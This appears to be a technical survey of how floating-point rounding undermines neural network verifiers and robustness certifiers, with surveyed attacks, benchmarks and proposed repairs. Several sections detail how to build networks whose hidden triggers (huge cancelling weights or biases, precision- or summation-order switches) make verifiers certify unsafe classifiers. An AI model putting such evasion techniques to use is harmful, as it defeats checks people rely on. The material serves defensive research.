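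Mixed-integer optimisation describes the network exactly instead. For the neuron a, it adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge x,\qquad a\le d,\qquad a\le x+1-d.$$

If d is 1, these constraints force a to equal x, and if d is 0, they force a to be 0. An optimiser then searches for the smallest margin over all inputs and all settings of such variables. If that margin is positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the optimiser has found a counterexample. MIPVerify, a verifier of this kind, is complete, which means that with exact arithmetic and enough time it always determines whether the property holds. In practice, it uses an optimiser such as Gurobi, which calculates in double precision.

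### Early attacks on MIPVerify

A proof is most fragile when the smallest margin is barely positive. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in networks they had trained with a standard method to resist small image changes. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the certificate was about to fail. They then used MIPVerify to find the image in the certified region with the smallest margin, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping each change that lowered the margin computed by the actual network.

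The test covered 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image inside the certified region that the network labelled differently from the original. The Winograd method, which rearranges the arithmetic to save multiplications and has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses linear bounds, did better. It proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits safe but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to the limit. That looseness happened to leave room for rounding error, but Jia and Rinard still got false proofs from CROWN when they chose the network's weights themselves.

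In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network to exploit rounding inside MIPVerify's optimiser. One neuron added a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1, and correctly got 1. The optimiser could add the terms in another order, lose the 1 to rounding and get 0. All three optimisers they tried made this mistake in every test of the basic design, with ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰.

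They used this neuron as a switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network moved every label up by one, so that a 3 became a 4. MIPVerify reported that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, although the correct figure was 100%.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of smaller weights, which average only about 2.1 with 50 layers. As a defence, they changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This doesn't affect how an ordinary network behaves, but ω and −ω no longer cancel. The remainder is millions of times larger than the 1, so rounding no longer decides the result. About half the time, this disabled the backdoor permanently.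 In a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In that attack, the verifier miscalculated a sum that the deployed network calculated correctly, so a verifier with exact arithmetic would have found the backdoor. Szász and colleagues instead built networks that are safe in exact arithmetic but unsafe when they run.

The distinction between theoretical and practical soundness can be stated formally. Let f(x) be the exact margin and r(x) the set of margins that the deployed program may return for the same input, since the order of addition can vary. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it reports a property as true, f(x) ≥ 0 for every real x in the region. It is practically sound if, whenever it reports a property as true, every value in r(x) is at least zero for every x in the region that the number format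 can represent. Neither kind of soundness implies the other.

A single sum is enough to separate them:

$$\underbrace{1+1+\dots+1}_{512\text{ ones}}+2^{53}-2^{53}.$$

In double precision, adding from left to right gives 512, then 2⁵³ + 512, which the format can represent exactly, and finally 512. If the program starts with 2⁵³ instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

If a verifier uses interval arithmetic in the left-to-right order, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 512. This correctly bounds the real sum but excludes the 0 that a deployed program can return. In the other order, each addition of 1 leaves the lower bound at 2⁵³ and raises the upper bound by 2, so the final interval runs from 0 to 1,024 and contains both results.

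Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic always covers the program's result if the verifier and the program add in the same order. If the program's order is unknown, a safe lower bound requires an order that gives the smallest possible result. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find that order. For 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would mean no efficient method exists for every case.

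More advanced bound propagation has the same weakness. Its formulas help when the same input appears in several places, but here every term is a constant, so the verifier adds the terms in some order. DeepZ, another verifier, widens its intervals to allow for rounding, but the extra width also depends on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues show that nine ones and one 2⁵³ are enough to make it fail.

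### Networks that react to their surroundings

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues put sums like these into a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. If a sum gives the wrong kind of result, it triggers the network to shift every label by one, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The trigger depends only on the precision or the order of addition, so it needs no special input.

The precision trigger is 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. One version of the network worked normally in float64 and failed in float32, and another did the opposite. The behavior of three further networks depended on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran these networks in PyTorch and in Flux, a Julia library, on a CPU and a GPU. They also varied the batch size, the number of images the network handles at once.

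| Trigger | Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order1 | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order2 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order2 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order3 | 1 or 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

In the first two rows, the Order1 network got nearly everything wrong at a batch size of 1 but worked normally at 10, even though the weights, library and graphics card were the same.

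They then ran ten verifier configurations, covering eight methods, on the networks. The correct answer in each case was that none of the first 100 test images was safe.

| Trigger | Sum | Exact value | Result that shifts the labels | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 in one version, 1 in the other | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Fifteen groups, each adding 2⁵³ in quarters, then 1, then −2⁵³ in quarters | 15 | Anything but 0 | 0 of 10 |
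| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ | 2 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ | 512 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers that missed a trigger typically certified 97 of the 100 images, as they did for the original network.

These results differ in how serious they are. Nine configurations used float64 and were tested on the network that fails in float32. Their verdicts were correct for the exact network but wrong for a normal deployment, since neural networks usually run in float32. The tenth, a float32 version of β-CROWN (a component of α,β-CROWN), was tested on the network that fails in float64. The exact sum also shifts that network's labels, so β-CROWN was wrong even about the exact network. Its bounding library ignores rounding error.

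The Order3 result is more hypothetical, because few orders of addition set off its trigger and none of the eight environments used one. Szász and colleagues argue that a practically sound verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. The verifiers that caught Order2 may also have done so by chance, because they computed wider intervals or added in a different order and the result happened to include 0.

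### How much ordinary networks are at risk

Someone has to build these triggers deliberately, most plausibly a supplier who submits a network for certification and also controls how it runs. Zombori and colleagues point out that verification usually covers the structure of a network and leaves details such as the order of addition to whoever deploys it. Szász and colleagues concede that very large weights make their own triggers quite obvious, and they describe their motivation as theoretical.

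Shorter number formats would make the weights less conspicuous. The trigger needs a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. The smallest such number is 2⁵³ in float64, about 17 million in float32, 2,048 in float16 and 256 in bfloat16. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers often keeps the running sum in float32, which would raise the threshold back to about 17 million.

Without an attacker, rounding seems to matter mainly for inputs very close to the limit. Jia and Rinard used ordinary training, but they searched for images whose certificates were about to fail. Zombori and colleagues provide some evidence about more typical images. They changed every weight in their original digit classifier by up to one part in a million, about 17 times the unit roundoff of float32, and MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. But they tested only one small network, and rounding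 errors can build up over the many layers of a large one.

A designer could require a slightly larger radius or margin than the application needs. This would have excluded the darkened images, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error. An attacker who chooses the weights can make that error as large as the attack requires.

Even a tiny rounding error can break some properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In float32 it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the larger number past 16, where neighbouring float32 numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator is rounded up. A proof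 in exact arithmetic that a network's output never decreases can therefore be false for the deployed program, even without tampering.

### Wrong verdicts in competitions

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems. At VNN-COMP, a tool that gives a wrong proof normally loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties in one benchmark of image classifiers were true, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all of ACT's answers counted as correct. They may well be correct, but ACT gave ten incorrect results in other benchmarks.

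Test problems with known answers can reveal bugs in verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attack almost everywhere else. Many verifiers run a quick search for counterexamples before starting the expensive proof, so hiding the counterexamples from that search tests the proof method itself. The original collection had 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) explains that every SoundnessBench property in the 2025 contest was false, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 set of 60 problems also included true properties.

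Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks. Half of its 100 puzzles have a solution, which becomes a counterexample, and half have none. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | Overall place | Incorrect results in all regular benchmarks | SoundnessBench: correct / incorrect (of 60) | SAT ReLU: correct / incorrect (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 59 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
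| Vibecheck | 2 | 0 | 53 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 0 | 21 / 0 | 89 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | 27 / 8 | 100 / 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 | 14 / 0 | 99 / 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | 11 / 0 | 65 / 14 |

The published totals of incorrect results combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. The largest total, 955, belongs to a new tool called Agate, whose developer attributed the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. Such a bug makes a tool unreliable but does not cause it to certify an unsafe network. The totals also do not show how many errors came from rounding.

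The winner's only incorrect result was on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. Vibecheck made no errors on that or any other regular benchmark. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Making no errors in the contest is good evidence against common bugs, but the judges run counterexamples in one fixed software environment on a CPU. They would miss a network that fails only on a graphics card or at another precision.

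One test that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within the verifier's bounds, as ACT does. A value outside the bounds reveals an error even if the final label is right, but finding none proves nothing about untested inputs. Ladner and colleagues also want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Fixing the order or removing the rounding

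The most direct remedy is to make the deployed program always add numbers in the same order. A verifier can then calculate its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding rules, which makes bound propagation practically sound. The result covers only that program, so a new library or even a new batch size could require another proof. The fast parallel routines that most networks use may also not keep a fixed order.

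A verifier can also cover every order of addition at once by using the general bound on the error of a sum. The example has 513 additions, and the absolute values of its terms add up to about 2⁵⁴. With a unit roundoff of 2⁻⁵³, the error is at most about 513 × 2⁻⁵³ × 2⁵⁴ = 1,026, so every order gives a result between −514 and 1,538, a range that includes 0. This avoids searching for the worst order, but the bounds are looser and the verifier still needs the precision. It also needs the formula, because methods such as Winograd's add up different terms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers rounding in a different kind of certificate, based on how fast a network's output can change.

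Integer arithmetic avoids the problem. Adding 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ as 64-bit integers gives 512 in every order because no step rounds. Fixed-point arithmetic works the same way, storing each number as a whole-number multiple of a small step such as 1/1,024. Sums are exact as long as they stay within range. Products may need rounding, but the size of that error is known in advance. Szász and colleagues regard this approach as a promising route to practical soundness.

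Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of 1/16 and every weight a multiple of 1/64. Each exact sum of their products is then a multiple of 1/1,024. If the rounding error is always less than 1/2,048, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/1,024 recovers the exact value. Any summation order and any hardware within that error limit will give the same answer. However, the network has to work well with such coarse numbers, and at the time there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

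### Verifiers that account for floating point

If the network must stay in floating point, the verifier has to account for rounding. Jia and Rinard considered using exact fractions in verifiers based on optimisation, but doubted that they would be fast enough. An exact result would also apply only to a network that ran in exact arithmetic. They thought it more practical to round every bound in the safe direction.

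Linear programs, which mixed-integer optimisers solve repeatedly, show how this works. Suppose the optimiser has to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each entry of x between known limits. For any list y of nonnegative numbers,

$$c\cdot x\;\ge\; y\cdot b+(c-A^{T}y)\cdot x.$$

The verifier can take y from an ordinary optimiser and use interval arithmetic to find the smallest possible value of the right-hand side within the limits. If rounding has made y slightly wrong, the bound is weaker but still valid, so nobody has to trust the optimiser, as with the interval check on a safety filter's command. This protects against errors like those Zombori and colleagues exploited, but to cover the deployed network as well, the constraints must allow for the rounding in each layer. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, a more recent paper, applies mixed-integer linear programming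 to floating-point networks.

PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026 without an incorrect result, uses bound propagation and accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU. Its developers do not claim the same for its faster GPU mode. The results of Szász and colleagues also raise the question of whether any such tool's bounds cover only the network computed in exact arithmetic or also every order in which the deployed program might add numbers.

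The most literal approach is to verify the program's code. Software verifiers translate a C program and a property into logical constraints, with exact rules for each floating-point operation, and then search for an input that breaks the property. They therefore account for the number format and, for sequential code, the order of addition. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answers in advance. For a function of one float32 number, for example, they could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs.

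On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also did not fully support standard mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose results can vary between libraries. Supplying the code for these functions helped little. The tools had improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the tests. The yearly software verification contest has included the new version since its 2026 edition.

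## A formally verified robustness certifier and its false certificates

A certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change, needs only a short calculation for each input and does not have to reason about every operation in the network. It is therefore small enough for people to prove its code correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved this for their certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The following year, Murray published false certificates from the verified program, along with a repair, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

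### The Lipschitz check

The method comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). For an input x and each class j other than the winner, let m_j(x) be the winner's score minus the score for j. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes this margin by at most L_j d. The certifier then accepts x at radius ε if

$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon\quad\text{for every other class } j.$$

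If the margin starts above L_j ε, it stays positive for every input within distance ε, so the label stays the same. Distance here is the straight-line distance between two images as lists of pixel values, whereas the radii in the previous section limited the change to each pixel.

Multiplying by a matrix W stretches distances by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases a distance. The certifier therefore computes L_j by multiplying together the spectral norms of all the hidden layers and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

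For example, suppose a network has inputs p and q, and its scores for two classes are ReLU(2p) and ReLU(q). The hidden layer stretches distances by at most 2, and the difference between the output rows is (1, −1), whose length is 1.41, so L is 2.83. At p = 1 and q = 0.5, the scores are 2 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5. At a radius of 0.3, Lε is 0.85 and the certifier accepts. At 0.6, Lε is 1.70 and it does not accept, even though the nearest input with a different label is 0.67 away. L is too high because no single movement of the input achieves the maximum stretch in both layers.

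This caution leaves less room for rounding error as the radius shrinks. Near this input, the margin actually changes by at most 2.24 per unit of distance, so the check has about 0.59ε to spare at radius ε. That is 0.18 at a radius of 0.3 but only 6 × 10⁻⁸ at a radius of 10⁻⁷, about the size of a single float32 rounding error for numbers between 1 and 2.

### Bugs in the unverified certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the original certifier issue false certificates. The first relies on a bug in the calculation of spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, which made the result too small when the weights were small. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged.

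Tobler and colleagues did this to a classifier of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The certifier reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the team found a nearby image that the network labeled differently.

The second bug was in how the program compared scores. If every class had the same score, the program certified the input at any radius, although a tie is where the label can change. The third problem was that the computed Lipschitz constants were rounded to zero for a network with weights around 10⁻³⁸, so every input passed.

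Even without these bugs, the original method could give an L that was too small. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below and is too low if the program stops early.

### What the Dafny proof covers

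Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. They replaced the norm estimate with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. This method uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm gives a closer estimate of the original spectral norm. The hidden layer in the example has diagonal entries 2 and 1, so the first estimate is √5, or about 2.236. After one multiplication the entries are 4 and 1, and the estimate is the square root of √17, or about 2.031. A second multiplication brings it to about 2.001, still above the true value of 2.

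The program calculates with exact fractions. During Gram iteration, it shortens them to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable and adds back an upper bound on the resulting error. It takes square roots with Heron's method, starting from a guess that is too high so that no later guess falls below the true root.

Dafny's verifier proved that if the program accepts a list of scores, every input within ε of an input that produces those scores has the same label. The proof takes as axioms the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two standard facts about norms that Gram iteration uses. It also relies on Dafny's verifier and compiler being correct.

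The specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. The certifier uses exact fractions, but the deployed network computes its scores in floating point. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work.

At a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. After that, certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds.

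### Counterexamples at tiny and standard radii

Murray first looked for false certificates close to a decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal scores. The search began with a test image and found a nearby point with a different label. It then shortened the line between them until the certifier accepted the first endpoint at a radius that included the second, even though the deployed network gave them different labels. Finally, it moved the first point outwards to make the radius as large as possible.

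Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three networks in float16, float32 and float64. Tobler and colleagues had trained the networks to classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. A separate check in exact fractions confirmed every pair. In float32 the radii were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs show that the certificate can be false for the deployed network, but not that anyone could fool the networks in practice. The theorem Dafny checked remains true because it concerns exact arithmetic.

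Murray then searched for counterexamples at the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, starting from every test image that the certifier accepted. An attack program changed each image in up to 200 small steps that lowered the margin, with five restarts, and rounded each result to the brightness levels of an image file. It found no counterexamples for the networks as trained, but the search was not exhaustive, so some may still exist.

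An attacker who controls the network can do much better by adding biases. Murray added a large number B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and chose the output biases to cancel its effect. The Lipschitz constants stay the same, because they limit the difference between two outputs and a bias adds the same amount to both. In exact arithmetic, the scores change only because the inputs to the last ReLU are now all positive, so the ReLU no longer does anything.

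In float32, rounding errors remain after the large numbers cancel. Neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to a hidden value of 0.7 gives 1,000,000.6875, and subtracting the million leaves 0.6875. The output layer adds further errors when it multiplies these large numbers by the weights and sums the results.

| Network | Radius | Added bias B | Spacing of float32 numbers near B | Certified images with a counterexample |
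|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 0.0625 | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3,000,000 | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4,000,000 | 0.25 | 370 (7.9%) |

These are ordinary test images at radii that people use to compare certifiers, but the networks' biases would be as easy to notice as the large weights in the earlier backdoors. The Dafny proof does not cover these networks, because its specification has no biases. But Tobler and colleagues considered biases a straightforward addition, and a real-arithmetic proof that included them would permit the same certificates.

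### Why a larger constant does not help

No increase in L would be large enough to allow for rounding, because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. At a step, the output jumps by a fixed amount however close together the two inputs are, so the change in output divided by the distance between inputs has no upper limit.

For example, adding a million to x and subtracting it again should return x, so the output should change at a rate of 1. In float32, the result for x = 0.03125 is 0, because the sum falls halfway between two float32 numbers and the tie rule rounds it down. For the next float32 number above 0.03125, about 4 × 10⁻⁹ away, the result is 0.0625. The rate of change between these two inputs is about 17 million, and it is finite only because float32 numbers have finite spacing. With an L that large, the certifier would reject every useful radius.

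### Bounding the rounding error separately

Murray instead keeps the real-arithmetic constant and limits the rounding error separately. Let m̂ be the margin that the deployed network computes and m the exact one. Let E_ctr be a limit on the difference between them at the input x, and E_ball a limit on the difference anywhere within ε of x. For any x′ in that region,

$$\hat m(x')\ \ge\ m(x')-E_{\text{ball}}\ \ge\ m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{ball}}\ \ge\ \hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{ctr}}-E_{\text{ball}}.$$

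The Lipschitz constant appears only in the middle step, which compares two exact margins. The certifier accepts x if the last expression is positive for every other class. In the earlier example, at a radius of 0.5, x passes the old check by 1.5 − 1.41 = 0.09. If rounding could change the margin by up to 0.05 at each input, the new check would reject x.

The certifier calculates the error limits one layer at a time. If D is the limit on the error after one layer, the limit after the next is

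$$D_{\text{next}}=\alpha D+\beta.$$

The first term is the error already in the layer's input, multiplied by α. This factor is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, because the layer stretches errors as it stretches any other difference. The second term covers new rounding and follows from the earlier bound for a sum of n products. It is roughly n·u·‖|W|‖·r, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, u is the unit roundoff, |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and r is an upper bound on the size of the layer's input throughout the region.

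This formula detects the attack that uses large biases. In the MNIST network, adding a million to each of 128 neurons makes r about 11 million. With u = 2⁻²⁴, the product n·u·r is about 86, and multiplying it by the size of the output weights gives an error limit much larger than the margins. The repaired certifier therefore accepts nothing from these networks.

The error formulas hold only if no intermediate value overflows to infinity. Before each layer, the certifier uses the previous layer's error limit to check that no single product or complete sum can exceed the largest finite floating-point number anywhere in the region. If the check passes, the certifier can calculate the error limit for that layer.

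Murray also calculates the spectral norms faster by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven limit on its rounding error. The CIFAR-10 calculation, which took Tobler and colleagues 19 hours in exact fractions, now takes about 20 seconds.

### The cost in certified inputs

The float32 certifier accepts fewer inputs than the real-arithmetic one because it has to allow for the worst-case rounding error. When a developer evaluates a network before deployment, measurements can recover some of the lost certificates. The certifier runs the network on x in both float32 and float64, measures the difference, and adds the much smaller limit on the float64 error. The sum is a tighter limit on the error at x, but the certifier cannot repeat the measurement for all the other inputs in the region. Measurements can optionally tighten the limits on the sizes of the intermediate values as well.

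Murray compared the method with ERAN, which contains the DeepZ verifier mentioned earlier and a newer one, DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors, accounts for rounding in the network. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly and each tool certifies. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and the two versions have 62 and 47 classes.

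| Network | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with all measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

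Ensuring floating-point soundness loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where the basic float32 check loses more than half. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 result to the task rather than the size of the network. On a particle physics task, widening each hidden layer from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

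The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN only has to cover a box that fits inside Murray's ball, and Murray modified GPUPoly to calculate in float64 and to allow for float32 rounding only in the network's multiplications, not its additions. GPUPoly's standard float32 setting certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the other networks. ERAN loses so much because it adds a rounding allowance for each product, and these build up through the network's width and depth.

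All five networks came from a training method that keeps Lipschitz constants small, which suits Murray's approach, so ERAN may compare better on networks trained in other ways.

Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. When they accounted for the network's rounding, both tools kept all their certificates in float64 but certified nothing in float16.

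### The trusted base of the repaired certifier

The two certifiers leave different parts unproved. Tobler and colleagues proved that their code meets its specification, but the specification describes a network in exact arithmetic. Murray proved a theorem about the network in floating point, but the certifier that produced the results is an unverified Python program, so a mistake in it could still cause a false certificate.

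The theorem's proof is in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It builds on LAProof. Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof* describes LAProof as a collection of proofs that linear algebra algorithms are accurate within stated bounds and that certain C programs implement them correctly. Murray's proof adds ten axioms, which state that a spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties. It also uses up to six axioms from Rocq's standard library.

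The Python program uses exact fractions for everything except the spectral norms, which it calculates in float64 with a runtime check for overflow. In Murray's tests, its real-arithmetic part reproduced the reference results from the Dafny certifier, and the program rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. This is good evidence that the repair works against the known attacks, but a program could pass these tests and still accept some other unsafe input.

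The theorem also assumes that the network rounds the result of every operation to the nearest representable number and that its activation functions introduce no rounding, as with ReLU. The Rocq proof does not yet cover hardware that replaces the tiniest results with zero, although Murray gives a pen-and-paper extension for it. The theory does not cover hardware-specific routines or operations that combine several steps into one.

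### What AI-written proofs leave to people

Murray used AI to help write the Rocq proofs. This has little effect on whether the proofs are valid, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) makes the same point about Lean, a similar proof system whose kernel applies the same rules to human and machine proofs. But the kernel cannot detect when a correctly proved statement is the wrong one. The Dafny verifier likewise accepted a theorem about exact arithmetic that people might apply to a floating-point network.

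AI makes such proofs much quicker to produce. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a Rocq proof of about 7,800 lines that Claude Code wrote in roughly 96 hours. A person guided it but wrote none of the proof. Human experts took several months to write a closely related proof of 5,300 lines. At that speed, it may become practical to verify Murray's Python program too, or to redo a proof when the deployment environment changes.

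The part of a formal proof that people need to read can be small. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined ten Lean proofs released by OpenAI and found that the theorem statements made up only 0.263% of the text. However, these statements relied on 218 custom definitions, and a reader would have to compare each with its usual meaning. Similarly, a reader of Murray's proof would have to check the definitions of the network, its rounding and the region around an input.

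Readers also have to check what a proof assumes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. Rocq has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Murray ran it on each numbered result, and it listed only the sixteen axioms already mentioned. A person still has to confirm that the ten new ones are true, since a false axiom could make a false theorem provable.

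Another audit in the same paper found formal statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met. The experiments make this unlikely for Murray's theorem, because the certifier found the conditions held for most test images outside CIFAR-10. But that evidence depends on the Python program calculating the same quantities as the theorem, which someone has to check by comparing the two line by line.

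## Wrong answers from probabilistic model checkers

A robustness certificate covers one input to a network. An agent that acts over many steps needs a different guarantee, usually a limit on the probability that it ever reaches a bad state. Probabilistic model checkers, including the widely used PRISM, Storm and mcsta, calculate this probability from a model of the agent and its surroundings. Some safety filters for learning agents rely on their results. Those results can be wrong because the calculation stopped too soon or rounding moved a probability to the wrong side of a limit.

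### How a model checker calculates risk

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses among several actions. An action leads to the next state at random, with known probabilities. Let v(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s. It is 1 in a bad state, and everywhere else

$$v(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

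Model checkers usually solve this equation by value iteration. They start with v = 0 in every state that isn't bad, use the right-hand side to calculate new values, and repeat. After k rounds, v(s) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within k steps, so it approaches the true value from below.

The risk of a single action is the equation's sum for that action alone. This assumes that the agent takes the action once and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose a shortcut past a staircase gives a robot a 2% chance of falling and otherwise takes it to a place where the lowest achievable risk is 1%. The risk of the shortcut is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%.

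### Shields for learning agents

A shield blocks actions whose risk is too high, which is useful in reinforcement learning because an agent learning by trial and error would otherwise try dangerous actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields with a version of Storm. The user supplies a model, a description of the bad states and a risk threshold, such as 5%. One kind of shield offers the agent only the actions within the threshold, and another replaces a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If every action exceeds the threshold, the first kind allows only the least risky.

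In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) describe an earlier design that allows an action if its risk multiplied by δ is no more than the risk of the safest action available. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the minimum risk. They used Storm to calculate the risk of being caught within the next ten steps of Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won none with or without the shield, partly because ten steps gave too little warning that the ghosts were surrounding it.

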